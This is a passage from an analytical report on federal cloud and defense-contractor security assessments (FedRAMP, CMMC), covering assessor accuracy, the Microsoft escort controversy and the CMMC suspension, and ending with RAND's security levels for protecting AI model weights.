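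Hillmer has pleaded not guilty. Her lawyers argued that the indictment was too vague to defend against and asked the court to make the government list each allegedly false statement. Judge Loren AliKhan refused on June 17, 2026. She found that prosecutors had identified the key documents and five groups of controls, and had supplied some 17 million pages of evidence, including more than 30 reports of witness interviews. The ruling left the case headed for trial, and none of the allegations has been proved.

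If the allegations are true, the deception worked, and at least one assessor repeated the vendor's claims under its own name. Prosecutors say that false statements appeared in the security assessment reports, which assessors write, as well as in the company's own plans. Neither the opinion nor the Justice Department's release describes how the assessors tested the platform, so it is hard to judge how careful they were. Some of the alleged gaps should have been fairly easy to find. For example, an assessor can pick accounts at random and try to log in without the hardware token that the security plan requires. That test is much harder to fake than a demonstration by the vendor's staff on an account they have prepared.

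Employees and outside consultants repeatedly warned Hillmer about the gaps, according to the indictment. Kratos's warning, as the court describes it, also went to her. Accenture says it brought the matter to the government after an internal review, so the problem seems to have come out through the company rather than through FedRAMP or an assessor. An assessor that had spoken privately with the engineers might have heard about it sooner.

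The obstruction charges treat a private assessor as a federal auditor, even though the vendor pays it. That gives vendors a strong reason not to lie to assessors, but it does much less about a vendor that fails to produce a diagram, because failing to provide a document is not a false statement.

### Engineers in China

For years, Microsoft used engineers in China and other countries to maintain cloud systems for the US government. The Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft had Americans with security clearances, called "digital escorts", supervise the engineers' work. ProPublica found in 2025 that the escorts often lacked the technical skill to understand what the engineers were doing.

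Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the Defense Department that February. Two-thirds of the way through, the plan stated that a screened operator would provide "escorted access" when "non-screened personnel" asked for access. It did not mention that the unscreened people included foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. The department's IT agency accepted the plan.

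Microsoft used the same arrangement for GCC High. The Justice Department allows only US citizens to help maintain its systems unless it grants a waiver, and its IT specialists had recommended GCC High because they believed it could meet the department's security needs. Microsoft acknowledged that the security plan it gave the department did not mention foreign engineers, but said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. A Justice employee told ProPublica that officials learned of the practice from the outlet's reporting. Both accounts could be true if the people Microsoft told did not pass the information on, which is a good reason to put such information in the plan. ProPublica reported that Microsoft also confirmed a similar arrangement in GCC and said it had disclosed the details in its FedRAMP documents.

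It is unclear whether the assessor, Kratos, knew that unscreened personnel could include foreign workers. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not answer when ProPublica asked whether its assessors were aware. If they were, they apparently did not make sure that the government readers of their report, who would have wanted to know, found out. If they weren't, the vague wording misled them as well as the officials.

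Kratos told ProPublica that its work determines "if security controls are documented accurately". The passage on escorts could pass that test, because nothing in it was clearly false. Checking a document for accuracy will not reveal what the vendor left out unless the assessor also asks what the customer would need to know. Asking who the unscreened people were and where they worked would have been enough here. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Defense Department, blamed officials for "not asking the perfect question", but also said Microsoft should admit the practice was wrong.

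After ProPublica's first report in July 2025, Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Defense Department work, and later for government systems generally. *Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (Dudley, 2025) reported that the department had sent the company a "letter of concern" that August and was investigating whether any of the engineers had compromised national security. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Microsoft had designed the program to comply with contracting rules, but the program had exposed the department to "unacceptable risk".

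## How accurate and consistent are FedRAMP assessments?

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how often FedRAMP assessors are wrong. GAO reviewed federal use of cloud services in 2019, 2024 and 2026, but it relied on agencies' paperwork and participants' opinions and did not retest any cloud service. FedRAMP has since told assessors to stop enforcing unwritten requirements, which suggests one reason firms have reached different results.

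### How to measure accuracy and consistency

An assessment is accurate if its findings match the true state of the system. Assessors are consistent if they reach the same finding from the same evidence. They can be consistent without being accurate. For example, if every assessor accepts a screenshot of a login setting without trying to log in, they will all pass a system whose setting doesn't work.

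To measure accuracy, FedRAMP could send a different team to repeat a random sample of tests soon after the original assessment, as Duflo's engineers did with pollution readings in Gujarat. Repeating tests the service passed would be most useful, because providers will usually dispute mistaken failures themselves. To measure consistency, FedRAMP could have several firms assess the same system independently. Someone would still have to check the findings they agreed on, because the firms could all be wrong.

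Repeating full assessments would be expensive. One provider in GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) put the cost of its assessor alone at about $367,000, and at that price three assessments of one service would cost $1.1 million. Retesting a few controls at many services would be much cheaper. If FedRAMP retested five passed controls at each of 60 services and found no mistakes, it could be fairly confident that assessors wrongly pass fewer than 1% of controls. At a 1% error rate, 300 retests would turn up no mistakes only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). Mistakes probably cluster in particular firms and services, which is a reason to spread the retests widely.

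Assessors can agree often just by chance, which makes their agreement rate misleading. If two assessors each pass 95% of controls, they will agree on 90.5% of them even if their verdicts are unrelated (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the two assessors agree on 95% of controls, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. A few disagreements can also decide the outcome, as in the dispute between DoD OIG and DIBCAC over inactive accounts.

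### What GAO found in agencies' documents

GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) examined the files for ten systems that used FedRAMP-approved cloud services at four agencies: the Department of Health and Human Services, GSA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the US Agency for International Development. Providers had to have FedRAMP's 97 "core" controls retested at least once a year. GAO's auditors picked 24 of these controls and checked whether the documents covered them. They did not choose the agencies or the controls at random, so the results don't describe the whole government.

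Seven of the ten security assessment reports left out test results for some controls. The report for one GSA system left out results for 17 controls. Nine of the ten security plans did not fully describe how the controls worked, and none of the four agencies included everything OMB required in their plans for fixing weaknesses.

GAO was rating reports on the agencies' own share of the work, so its findings are not a verdict on FedRAMP assessors. A provider might supply a login system, for example, while the agency decides which employees get accounts. The FedRAMP assessor tests the provider's part, and the agency has to test the rest and write its own report. An agency may also have run a test even if the summary is missing. Agencies explained some gaps in their documents by saying they could not write down proprietary details about the provider's side of a shared control.

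GAO's evidence on the packages that came through FedRAMP was weaker because it relied on interviews. Agency officials said that the quality of approved packages varied, and that inconsistencies had forced some agencies to do extra work. They thought the Joint Authorization Board, a panel of chief information officers that approved some services for wide use at the time, reviewed packages more slowly but in more detail than single agencies did. GAO did not report how many officials held these views, and it did not compare the packages itself.

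In GAO's survey, 22 of 23 agencies called third-party assessments beneficial. Ten found them very beneficial, 11 moderately and one slightly. Officials said the assessments gave them assurance and shortened their own reviews. Shorter reviews are useful, but they don't show that the assessments are accurate, because a mistaken report would save an agency just as much time until someone discovered the mistake.

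By September 2026, GAO had closed at least 24 of its 25 recommendations as implemented. For example, GSA added the missing test results to its report, and FedRAMP clarified how agencies and providers divide their responsibilities. EPA did not finish its share until fiscal year 2025. None of the recommendations called for checking the accuracy of FedRAMP assessors.

### What cloud providers told GAO

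The complaints about inconsistent assessors come from a questionnaire that GAO gave to six agencies and 13 cloud providers for its 2024 report. GAO chose eight of the providers through a random sample of recently approved services and five because agencies used their services most. Two of the providers did not reply.

Three providers reported problems with assessors. Two said assessors did not always fully understand the FedRAMP process, and two said assessors interpreted the program's requirements inconsistently. One of them added that an assessor's interpretation could greatly increase its costs. Another provider had trouble finding an assessor that "aligned with their priorities and budget".

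GAO presented these as the providers' own experiences and did not examine the disputed assessments. A provider that moves to a stricter firm may well call the new firm inconsistent when the old one was too lenient. Providers answering a questionnaire like this will also mostly report demands that seem excessive, not lenient readings of the rules. It is also unclear whether the provider that complained about priorities and budget wanted a specialist in its technology or an easier assessment.

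FedRAMP had already begun to respond in August 2023, when it updated its training for assessors, including the part on documenting evidence. It also planned to start checking in October whether firms had staffed their assessments with qualified people. Such checks can keep out unqualified assessors, but qualified assessors can still interpret the same vague requirement differently.

The 2024 report made three recommendations, about tracking costs, finishing OMB's new guidance and explaining an encryption standard. Only the second, in which GAO asked OMB to address all the challenges that agencies and providers had raised, covered the complaints about assessors. In May 2026, GAO still listed all three as open. OMB had issued its final guidance in July 2024, but GAO had not yet confirmed what OMB had done in response to the recommendation.

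### Do agencies catch mistakes later?

An assessor's mistake does less harm if the agency using the service soon notices it. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (June 2026) suggests that agencies often would not notice soon. GAO looked at two cloud systems at each of four agencies: the State Department, the Department of Transportation, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the Small Business Administration (SBA).

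Agencies are supposed to keep checking a cloud service after they approve it, a practice called continuous monitoring. This means reviewing the provider's regular security reports, scanning for vulnerabilities and reading audit logs, which record what users and administrators do on the system. The four agencies did all of this for only three of the eight systems, two at Transportation and one at State.

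State could not show that it had reviewed the provider's reports for its remaining system. VA had no evidence that it collected or reviewed audit logs for either of its systems, although its policy required collecting them. SBA could not show that it had used scanning tools on either of its systems.

GAO also found that three of the eight systems had complete procedures for handling security incidents, and five had service agreements with measurable, enforceable performance targets. It based its ratings on documents, supplemented by interviews. Most of the agencies believed they were monitoring their systems, and some may have done so without keeping records. GAO made 12 recommendations, five each to VA and SBA and two to State. VA agreed with its five, State took no position, and SBA did not comment.

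GAO did not check the assessors' findings here either, but its results make those findings more important. If an assessor misses that former employees' accounts still work, the audit logs might show someone using one. An agency that doesn't read the logs probably won't learn of the problem until the next assessment, which the same firm may carry out.

### FedRAMP's campaign against "ghost rules"

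FedRAMP calls unwritten requirements "ghost rules". It now tells assessors that if they can't point to a requirement on its website, the requirement does not exist and they must not enforce it. Ghost rules could easily make assessment firms inconsistent with one another. For example, if a government reviewer once asked an assessor for a particular diagram, that assessor might demand one from every client, while competitors who had never heard of the request would not. Microsoft made a similar complaint about FedRAMP's own reviewers during the GCC High review.

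Along with this ban, FedRAMP requires assessors to check every written rule that applies to a service. Together, the ban and this requirement should give all firms the same checklist. The 2026 rulebook makes that checklist much longer by adding hundreds of rules, though FedRAMP expects most of the new checks to be "quick and simple". If fees don't rise, assessors could have less time for the difficult checks.

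The ban is weaker on the agency route. An agency that sponsors a service can still ask for extra testing, traditional reports or screenshots. If its expectations conflict with FedRAMP's, the assessor and provider have to meet both. Two providers with similar products could therefore face different demands from different sponsors.

Written rules also leave room for judgment about how much evidence is enough. FedRAMP suggests that a provider could show that its firewall works by reporting how much traffic it blocks. One assessor might accept a report of a million blocked connections, while another might ask to test the firewall because it could block that many and still leave one dangerous route open.

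Assessors might read the ban as a reason not to ask awkward questions. There may be no written rule requiring a provider to state which country its maintenance engineers work in, for example, but an agency would want to know. Assessors can still ask, though they can't fail the provider for breaking a rule that doesn't exist. FedRAMP's guidance also tells them to report risks and limits that matter to a potential customer.

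### Sampling and automated evidence

FedRAMP also wants assessors to use quantitative evidence where it answers the question, such as configuration data, event records or automated checks of every machine. This could remove a source of disagreement that has nothing to do with skill. Suppose a service has 1,000 servers, and 20 of them lack an important security update. Two equally careful assessors each check a random sample:

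| Servers each assessor checks | Chance that an assessor finds none of the 20 | Chance that only one of the two finds the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 30% |
| 25 | 60% | 48% |
| 100 | 12% | 21% |
| All 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

The two assessors disagree less often when they each sample ten servers than when they each sample 25, but only because both usually miss the problem. Checking every server makes them consistent and accurate, and software can often do that at little extra cost.

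The 2026 rules don't require this. Providers may use representative samples "as appropriate" if they document and explain them, and FedRAMP's guidance allows sampling when a full review is impossible or would add little. A provider that picks the servers itself could pick its best-maintained ones, so the assessor needs to look closely at how the provider chose them.

CMMC has a similar problem. *The Need for Standardized Evidence Sampling in CMMC Assessments* (Therrien and Hastings, 2026) notes that the program gives assessors little formal guidance on how to select evidence. The paper uses an anonymous survey of certified assessors to examine whether their practices differ. Repeat assessments would be needed to measure how often any differences change a result.

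Automated checks can also be wrong. If a script leaves out one group of servers, every assessor who uses it will get the same wrong answer. FedRAMP warns that "automation is not proof by itself" and that assessors must understand a tool well enough to test it. This matters most under 20x, the newer of FedRAMP's two sets of requirements, which relies heavily on automated evidence. After a 20x pilot, FedRAMP concluded that assessors needed more guidance to make their approach clear and consistent.

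None of these measures helps if the provider withholds the data or leaves servers outside the assessment boundary.

The rules on repeat testing also do more to correct mistaken failures than mistaken passes. Under Rev5, a control that fails one assessment must be tested again in the next one, while a control that passes may go up to three years without retesting unless it is on the yearly list. FedRAMP recommends assessing all controls every year but does not require it. The provider can use the same firm each time.

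### Why there is no error rate

The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (2019) was originally meant to review how FedRAMP accredited and authorized assessors. Early in their work, the auditors decided that the risks lay in the program office itself, so they audited its mission, goals and objectives instead.

Part of FedRAMP's stated mission was a program "capable of producing consistent independent, third-party assessments". The FedRAMP office had four goals and eight objectives for judging its progress. One objective was to complete every authorization within six months, but the goal "Maintain internal quality controls" had no objective. FedRAMP was therefore tracking speed more closely than quality. One of its officials told the auditors that it was under outside pressure to go faster at the time.

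FedRAMP agreed to revise its goals. Auditors from the GSA Office of Inspector General confirmed in *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2023) that it had done so, but they did not re-examine the subject of their original audit.

The Inspector General's two reports and GAO's three contain no error rate, repeat assessment or comparison of firms. FedRAMP's 2026 rules do not list a repeat assessment by another firm among assessors' duties. FedRAMP may have useful figures in its files, such as how often its reviewers send back each firm's work, but those would mostly reflect faults that reviewers can find by reading the documents.

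Without an error rate, nobody can say whether FedRAMP assessments are generally accurate. The GCC High review shows that an assessment can go badly wrong, but not how often. Agencies also have no sound basis for trusting one firm's reports more than another's, and a firm that does unusually careful work can't prove it to customers.

It will also be hard to tell whether the 2026 rules improve assessments. The new assessment rules apply to existing services starting with the first assessment begun after January 1, 2027. To get a baseline, FedRAMP would have to retest a sample of services assessed under the old rules, and do so soon, because providers keep changing their systems.

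## Is a paid outside assessment better than self-assessment or government inspection?

The Defense Department designed CMMC to check contractors' security through self-assessments, assessments by C3PAOs that the contractors pay, and the Department's own inspections. C3PAOs were to assess most contractors that hold defense-related CUI, but in July 2026 the Department suspended that part of the program and fell back mainly on self-assessment. Much of the evidence for and against each method emerged in the dispute that followed, and nearly everyone who supplied it had something to gain or lose.

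### What the Department suspended

On July 13, Kirsten Davies, the Department's chief information officer, suspended the second phase of CMMC. That phase would have required many contractors handling CUI to hold a C3PAO certificate before winning a contract, starting November 10. A companion memo told contracting officers to remove the requirement from open solicitations as soon as possible and from existing contracts at the next convenient modification, according to *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, a notice to clients of the law firm Holland & Knight (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026).

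The suspension also covers Level 3 assessments, which DIBCAC conducts, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026). The Department therefore suspended its compulsory government inspections as well as the private assessments. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements, assess themselves and affirm their compliance every year. The Department also plans "select government-led assessments", according to Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026).

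Davies gave three reasons: prohibitive costs, "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", and complicated regulatory timelines. She told MeriTalk that together these were driving small businesses and new entrants out of defense work. She added in the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) that there were too few assessors to do all the necessary evaluations by November.

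Two weeks earlier, the Cyber AB had told a public meeting that the requirement could start to appear in new solicitations on November 10, but that contractors did not all have to be certified by then. This account comes from *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log kept by Secureframe, which sells compliance software. If the Cyber AB was right, demand would have grown gradually as contracts came up for award, and the November shortage would have been milder than Davies suggested. But some large contractors were moving faster than the government. In April, L3Harris Missile Solutions had asked its suppliers for proof of certification by July 30.

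### The reform task force

Davies gave a new task force 60 days to review the whole program and about 15 more to write up its recommendations, which she promised to publish. Its members came from several Pentagon offices, the White House and the Small Business Administration (SBA), according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running*. Davies declined to name the members. The SBA had already taken a position, publicly welcoming the suspension the day it was announced.

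The Department also asked industry for comments and received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages. Davies said that more than half favored the pause. That is a weak measure of opinion, because the request was titled "Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden" and attracted companies that found compliance burdensome. The request had seven questions, which the SBA Office of Advocacy published. In one, the Department asked whether self-assessments had improved companies' security or served only for compliance. It did not ask whether C3PAOs had found weaknesses that self-assessments had missed, which it would need to know to choose between the two.

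Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on October 27 that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with the program's long-standing problems.

### How short is the supply of assessors?

The number of C3PAOs rose from 92 in December 2025 to more than 110 in August 2026. The number of certified assessors grew much faster, from 633 to over 1,100. C3PAOs had issued 1,074 certificates by the end of March and about 2,000 by mid-August, an increase of roughly 200 a month.

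Estimates of how many contractors need a certificate vary. PreVeil, which sells security and compliance software to contractors, estimates about 80,000. An IT executive quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) put the number at 100,000 and said about 1% of them had been certified by May. SBA (2026) counted more than 120,000 small businesses affected by the second phase, though some of them could have assessed themselves.

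Each certificate lasts three years, so even 80,000 contractors would need about 2,200 assessments a month, eleven times the recent rate. Under the rules, each assessment requires three certified assessors, two on the team and one to review its work. The next table shows how many assessments each group of three would have to complete in a year if all 1,100 assessors worked on nothing else. It also shows the number if every assessment used a group of two, which the Cyber AB has proposed allowing.

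| Contractors needing certificates | Assessments a year | Per group of three | Per group of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 26,667 | 73 | 48 |
| 100,000 | 33,333 | 91 | 61 |
| 120,000 | 40,000 | 109 | 73 |

A team of three assessors would have to finish more than one assessment a week even on the lowest estimate. That seems unrealistic, since they have to check 320 objectives in each one and many also do other work. Experts told Host that contractors already faced long waits before most of this demand arrived.

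The supply of assessors could grow, and the Cyber AB expects it to be sufficient by the end of 2028. One obstacle is that every assessor must pass a federal background investigation, which takes several months. The Cyber AB's *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), its August letter to the Department, proposed replacing the investigation with a commercial check. It pointed out that contractors' own staff handle CUI without such an investigation, while assessors will rarely see any. This is one of the letter's better suggestions, because it would increase the number of assessors without reducing the work done on each assessment.

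### GAO's warning in March

Four months before the suspension, GAO had warned that the Department was not prepared for a shortage. GAO compared the Department's planning documents with seven elements of a good strategy, such as clear goals and assigned responsibilities. The documents fully covered six but only partly covered the seventh, outside factors that could stop the program from working.

GAO identified three such factors:

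- The private sector might not supply enough assessors.
- Small businesses might leave defense work because of the cost.
- The requirements might change. NIST had issued a new edition of its standard in May 2024, but CMMC still used the old one, and updating the training and exams could take up to a year.

Officials told GAO that they had not analyzed these factors because the Department did not control them, and that they had not realized they needed to document them. They also said that senior officials could waive the assessment requirement for particular contracts if problems arose.

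GAO replied that waivers would leave the underlying problems in place and, if used often, could defeat the purpose of checking contractors. The Department also considered waivers inappropriate for work that only companies cleared for classified information could perform, so those companies' subcontractors would still have needed certificates even if no assessor was available.

GAO recommended that the Department assess and document the outside factors and plan how to deal with them, and the Department agreed. In July it suspended the second phase, citing two of the three factors, cost and a shortage of assessors. The suspension amounted to a much broader exemption than the waivers GAO had criticized. GAO's report supports the Department's complaint that assessors are scarce, but GAO did not examine their quality.

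### What an assessment costs

The Department estimates that a C3PAO assessment costs about $105,000, according to Fuentes and colleagues. PreVeil estimates $30,000 to $50,000, and the consultant Trey Hodgkins estimates $50,000 to $100,000. Differences in contractor size could explain much of this range.

The figure of nearly $600,000 that appeared in much of the debate is for the total cost of compliance, which includes far more than the assessor's fee. SBA estimated that this total can reach about $593,800 for a small company that needs a C3PAO and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself.

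By SBA's figures, a small company would still pay about two-thirds of the cost after the suspension. The $205,200 reduction is nearly twice the Department's estimate for the assessment. The rest of the reduction may be the cost of consultants, practice assessments and extra paperwork, though SBA did not itemize it in its announcement.

A company that spends much more preparing for an outside assessor than for its own review may be producing documents that don't improve security, or it may be fixing weaknesses it would otherwise have overlooked or ignored. In the second case, part of the saving from self-assessment comes from leaving those weaknesses unfixed. SBA's totals don't separate these two kinds of spending.

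The government could pay for the assessments instead. A Senate bill that stalled in July would have offered small businesses grants of up to $100,000 each, with a total limit of $50 million, enough for 500 companies at the full amount. The grants would have made certification more affordable without changing who picks the assessor.

### The evidence on self-assessment

Contractors that assess themselves report a score to the Department. A perfect score is 110, and each unmet requirement takes off points, with larger deductions for more important ones. The lowest possible score is −203.

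In June 2026, LOGZONE, an Alabama company, agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had made false claims on two Navy contracts. The government alleged that the company had failed to implement required security controls between May 2021 and March 2025. DIBCAC gave it a score of −170, which means it lost 280 of a possible 313 points. Fuentes and colleagues mention two other settlements under the False Claims Act, one for $4.6 million that involved inflated scores and one for $875,000 that involved false scores and missing controls. All three cases were settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

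The cases show that a self-reported score can be badly wrong for years before anyone acts, but not how common this is, because investigators pursue companies they already suspect. The Inspector General's 2019 finding that contractors applied the requirements inconsistently is less affected by this selection bias, but it predates CMMC.

Some of the best evidence against self-assessment comes from organizations with strong reasons to do it well. The Cyber AB admitted that its own self-assessments, despite its best efforts, "lacked the necessary rigor" of the practice assessment and the DIBCAC inspection that followed. The C3PAO candidate that failed on 23 requirements presumably thought it was ready too. If companies that specialize in this standard misjudge themselves, a small machine shop probably will as well.

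The Cyber AB's admission also supports its case for outside assessors, so it was not entirely against its interest. But its explanation is plausible. In a self-assessment, the people who assess a company's security often also run it, and every weakness they report to their managers can look like their own failure. A C3PAO depends on the client for its fee, but its staff did not build the client's network and don't have to defend past decisions about it.

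Self-assessment puts legal pressure on contractors to report accurately, which outside assessment partly removes. A senior official has to sign the yearly affirmation, and employees who know that it is false can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Fuentes and colleagues argue that the suspension increases legal risk for contractors, who no longer have an assessor's report to show that they acted in good faith. Their reasoning is sound, although they are lawyers who advise contractors on this risk and benefit if clients take it seriously.

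The threat works best on executives who know what the rules require and expect someone to check. PreVeil calls self-assessment without real consequences "proven ineffective". It recommends that small businesses assess themselves but keep evidence that the government can audit, while larger companies continue to use C3PAOs. PreVeil sells software for preparing that evidence, but its proposal would fix an obvious fault in self-assessment, since a score alone gives an inspector nothing to examine.

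### What government inspection can do

DIBCAC avoids the main conflict of interest, because the contractor neither chooses nor pays it. It also has legal backing that a C3PAO lacks. Government assessments at the Medium and High grades remain in force under a separate contract clause, so DIBCAC can still inspect a contractor during the suspension.

A government inspector is not independent of the Department, however, which has its own reasons to want a contractor to pass. If a company is the only maker of a missile part, failing it could delay the missile. Davies and her colleagues have said they want more suppliers and faster production. FedRAMP faced a similar problem with GCC High, which it approved partly because agencies already depended on the product. A government inspector may worry less than a C3PAO about losing a client, but more about disrupting a weapons program.

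The little evidence on DIBCAC's accuracy is favorable, but less so than it looks. The Inspector General's auditors watched three inspections and disputed only two of DIBCAC's 330 judgments, but those two would have changed the results of two of the inspections. The inspectors also knew they were being watched and may have been more careful than usual.

The main limitation of government inspection is capacity. DIBCAC did 357 assessments in total up to October 2024. Even if it did that many every year, each of 80,000 contractors would have only about a 1 in 224 chance of an inspection in any year. DIBCAC also has to inspect the C3PAOs, and 14 candidates were waiting for inspection in December 2025. Moving inspectors to contractors could therefore slow the growth of the private market.

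The Cyber AB calls it "infeasible" to build a government inspection service large enough for the whole program. It may be right, but a shortage of skilled people doesn't prove it, because private firms need them too. Suppose three inspectors can complete 25 assessments a year. Covering 80,000 contractors every three years would then take about 3,200 inspectors, whether they worked for the government or private firms. Private firms can probably hire faster and offer higher salaries. Contractors rather than taxpayers pay for private assessments at first, though they may pass much of that cost back to the Department in their prices.

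### The main parties and what they stand to gain

The Cyber AB says there is "absolutely no substitute" for third-party verification. It argues that self-assessment has already failed and that government inspection cannot grow large enough, leaving C3PAOs as the only option. The Cyber AB could lose much of its fee income if compulsory certification ended permanently.

The Cyber AB's argument by elimination shows that C3PAOs may be the only practical way to inspect everyone, but not that their inspections are accurate. The Cyber AB offers the roughly 2,000 certificates as proof that CMMC works, but careless assessors would also issue certificates. It also argues that certification can't be impossible for small companies, because about 80% of C3PAOs are small businesses that have met the same 110 requirements. But most of these companies sell cybersecurity expertise, and a manufacturer with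 no security staff would find the requirements much harder to meet.

MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, similarly called in-person, independent audits "a fundamental necessity." It based its comments partly on its experience of being assessed by several government bodies. MITRE does not depend on assessment fees as C3PAOs do, but its argument would support government inspection just as well.

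The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026) gives the opposing view from companies that sell to the government. The Coalition supports the pause and blames the shortage of C3PAOs for raising prices. Its members pay for assessments, so they have an interest in fewer assessments.

The Coalition attached anonymous comments from its members. In one, a small manufacturer called the assessment its largest cost "with the least direct return", because the security benefit comes from putting the controls in place beforehand. That is true of the visit itself, but the manufacturer might not have put all the controls in place if nobody was coming to check. Another member complained that consultants and C3PAOs can reach different conclusions about the same system, and argued that two companies with the same certificate may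 therefore have different protections. If so, a certificate is less informative than it appears, and adding more assessors would not help.

Industry is divided. Redspin's *Reforming CMMC RFI* backs the pause because current certification "does not scale" to more than 100,000 companies. Redspin sells advice, so it could earn money from a reformed program, but it also sells assessment support, and it would be odd for it to concede this if it were untrue. Several industry groups wanted the government to fix its labeling of CUI first. When officials mark harmless documents as CUI, contractors have to protect and assess systems that never needed it, regardless of who does the assessment.

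Davies's main argument is that "compliance doesn't equal security." An assessment shows whether a company met the rules on one day, but attackers can come at any time. She also criticizes CMMC for neglecting factory machines and control systems. Under the current rules, contractors must document these systems and assessors spot-check them, but the full 110 requirements do not apply.

These are fair criticisms of CMMC as a whole, but they don't favor self-assessment over a C3PAO. A Level 2 self-assessment uses the same 110 requirements, happens only once every three years, and also checks compliance at a single point in time. The Department removed the outside assessor without fixing the weaknesses Davies described. Her office has a stake in this because it must protect the Department's information while also helping to meet Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand for faster production.

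The Cyber AB has proposed changes that address her criticism more directly. It wants CMMC to add affordable penetration testing and give credit to companies that monitor their systems continuously. It also wants to let C3PAOs assess only the changed part of a system. A certified contractor that makes a significant change must now pay for a complete new assessment, which gives it a reason to put off security improvements.

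Large contractors' requirements for their suppliers offer informal evidence of what a certificate is worth. L3Harris Missile Solutions wanted its suppliers certified wherever the government contract required it. Lockheed Martin lets suppliers skip its cyber risk survey if they report Level 2 status, whether a C3PAO or the supplier itself did the assessment. Lockheed presumably has a lot to lose if a supplier leaks its designs, yet it treats the two kinds of assessment as equal for this purpose, perhaps only because the official status is convenient.

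According to Fuentes and colleagues, industry accounts indicate that C3PAO assessments have uncovered previously unknown violations of the rules on exporting military technology. This evidence is secondhand and includes no numbers, but it is the kind that would justify the expense of an outside assessment, because the contractors had apparently not found the violations themselves.

### How scarcity affects the quality of assessments

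A shortage of assessors should weaken the usual commercial pressure on them to be lenient. A C3PAO with a long waiting list can replace a client that leaves over a strict report, and that client may have to wait months for another firm.

But a long waiting list also makes the assessor's time more valuable. Suppose a team spends four weeks on each assessment and completes 13 a year. If it took three weeks instead, it could complete 17, and the extra four would bring in $200,000 at $50,000 each. The firm might save that week by preparing better, or by testing fewer accounts and accepting more screenshots as evidence. Contractors that have waited a long time for a certificate are unlikely to object to a quick assessment that they pass.

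Rapid growth also brings inexperience. At least two-fifths of the assessors who held certification in August 2026 had gained it since the previous December, so many can't have done more than a few CMMC assessments, whatever their earlier experience.

The suspension may have reversed these pressures. Firms that hired staff for the second phase now have fewer contractors that must use them, so losing a client over a strict report would hurt them more, and their assessors could be tempted to please clients. The Cyber AB warned that its network of firms could not survive another long interruption. If many C3PAOs close and the Department later restores the requirement, the remaining firms will again have more work than they can do, and their assessors could be tempted to hurry.

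### Comparing the methods directly

A C3PAO assessment is probably more accurate than an ordinary self-assessment, because the assessors did not build the system and the contractor must produce evidence for each objective. Nobody appears to have published an error rate for either method, so the size of the difference is unknown. DIBCAC has the least reason to please the contractor, so its findings should carry the most weight when the methods disagree, as CMMC's rules provide.

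DIBCAC is too small to inspect every contractor, but it could inspect a sample to find out how well self-assessment and C3PAO assessment work. It could choose 180 self-assessed contractors and 180 certified ones at random, retest the same dozen important requirements at each, and compare its results with what the contractor or C3PAO had reported. This would measure the difference between the two groups' rates of false passes to within about ten percentage points. Companies that chose to get certified may be more careful than the rest, so the comparison should adjust for company size and experience.

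If C3PAO reports turned out to be much more reliable, the Department would have a good reason to restore the requirement, at least for its most sensitive CUI. If they were hardly better, contractors could save the fee, and the Department could spend its effort on more inspections and on penalties for false scores.

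## Are these assessors able to judge an AI developer's security?

An assessor could apply every FedRAMP or CMMC requirement correctly and still not know whether a foreign government could steal an AI model. The requirements protect government information, while an AI developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Producing the weights takes enormous computing power, large amounts of data and years of private research. Someone who copies them can skip all of that and run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

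The most useful judgment would therefore name an attacker. Could this criminal group, this employee or this government copy the weights of this model?

### Security levels for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, offers a way to make that question precise. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, most from AI companies, the security industry and government. They sorted attacks into five categories by the attackers' resources and defined a security level (SL) for each.

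| Level | Attacks it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
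| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders are in the SL3 group even though they have much less money than a criminal gang, because they start with access.

None of the levels guarantees security. An SL4 system should "likely thwart most" standard state operations, but the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 of those a year. If a system stops 95% of them and the attempts are independent, a state that tries ten times would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^10).

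*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, sets separate levels for the research ideas behind a model. Ideas are harder to protect than weights because an employee can give one away in a conversation. A developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2, so an assessor who reports a level has to specify whether it applies to the weights or the ideas.

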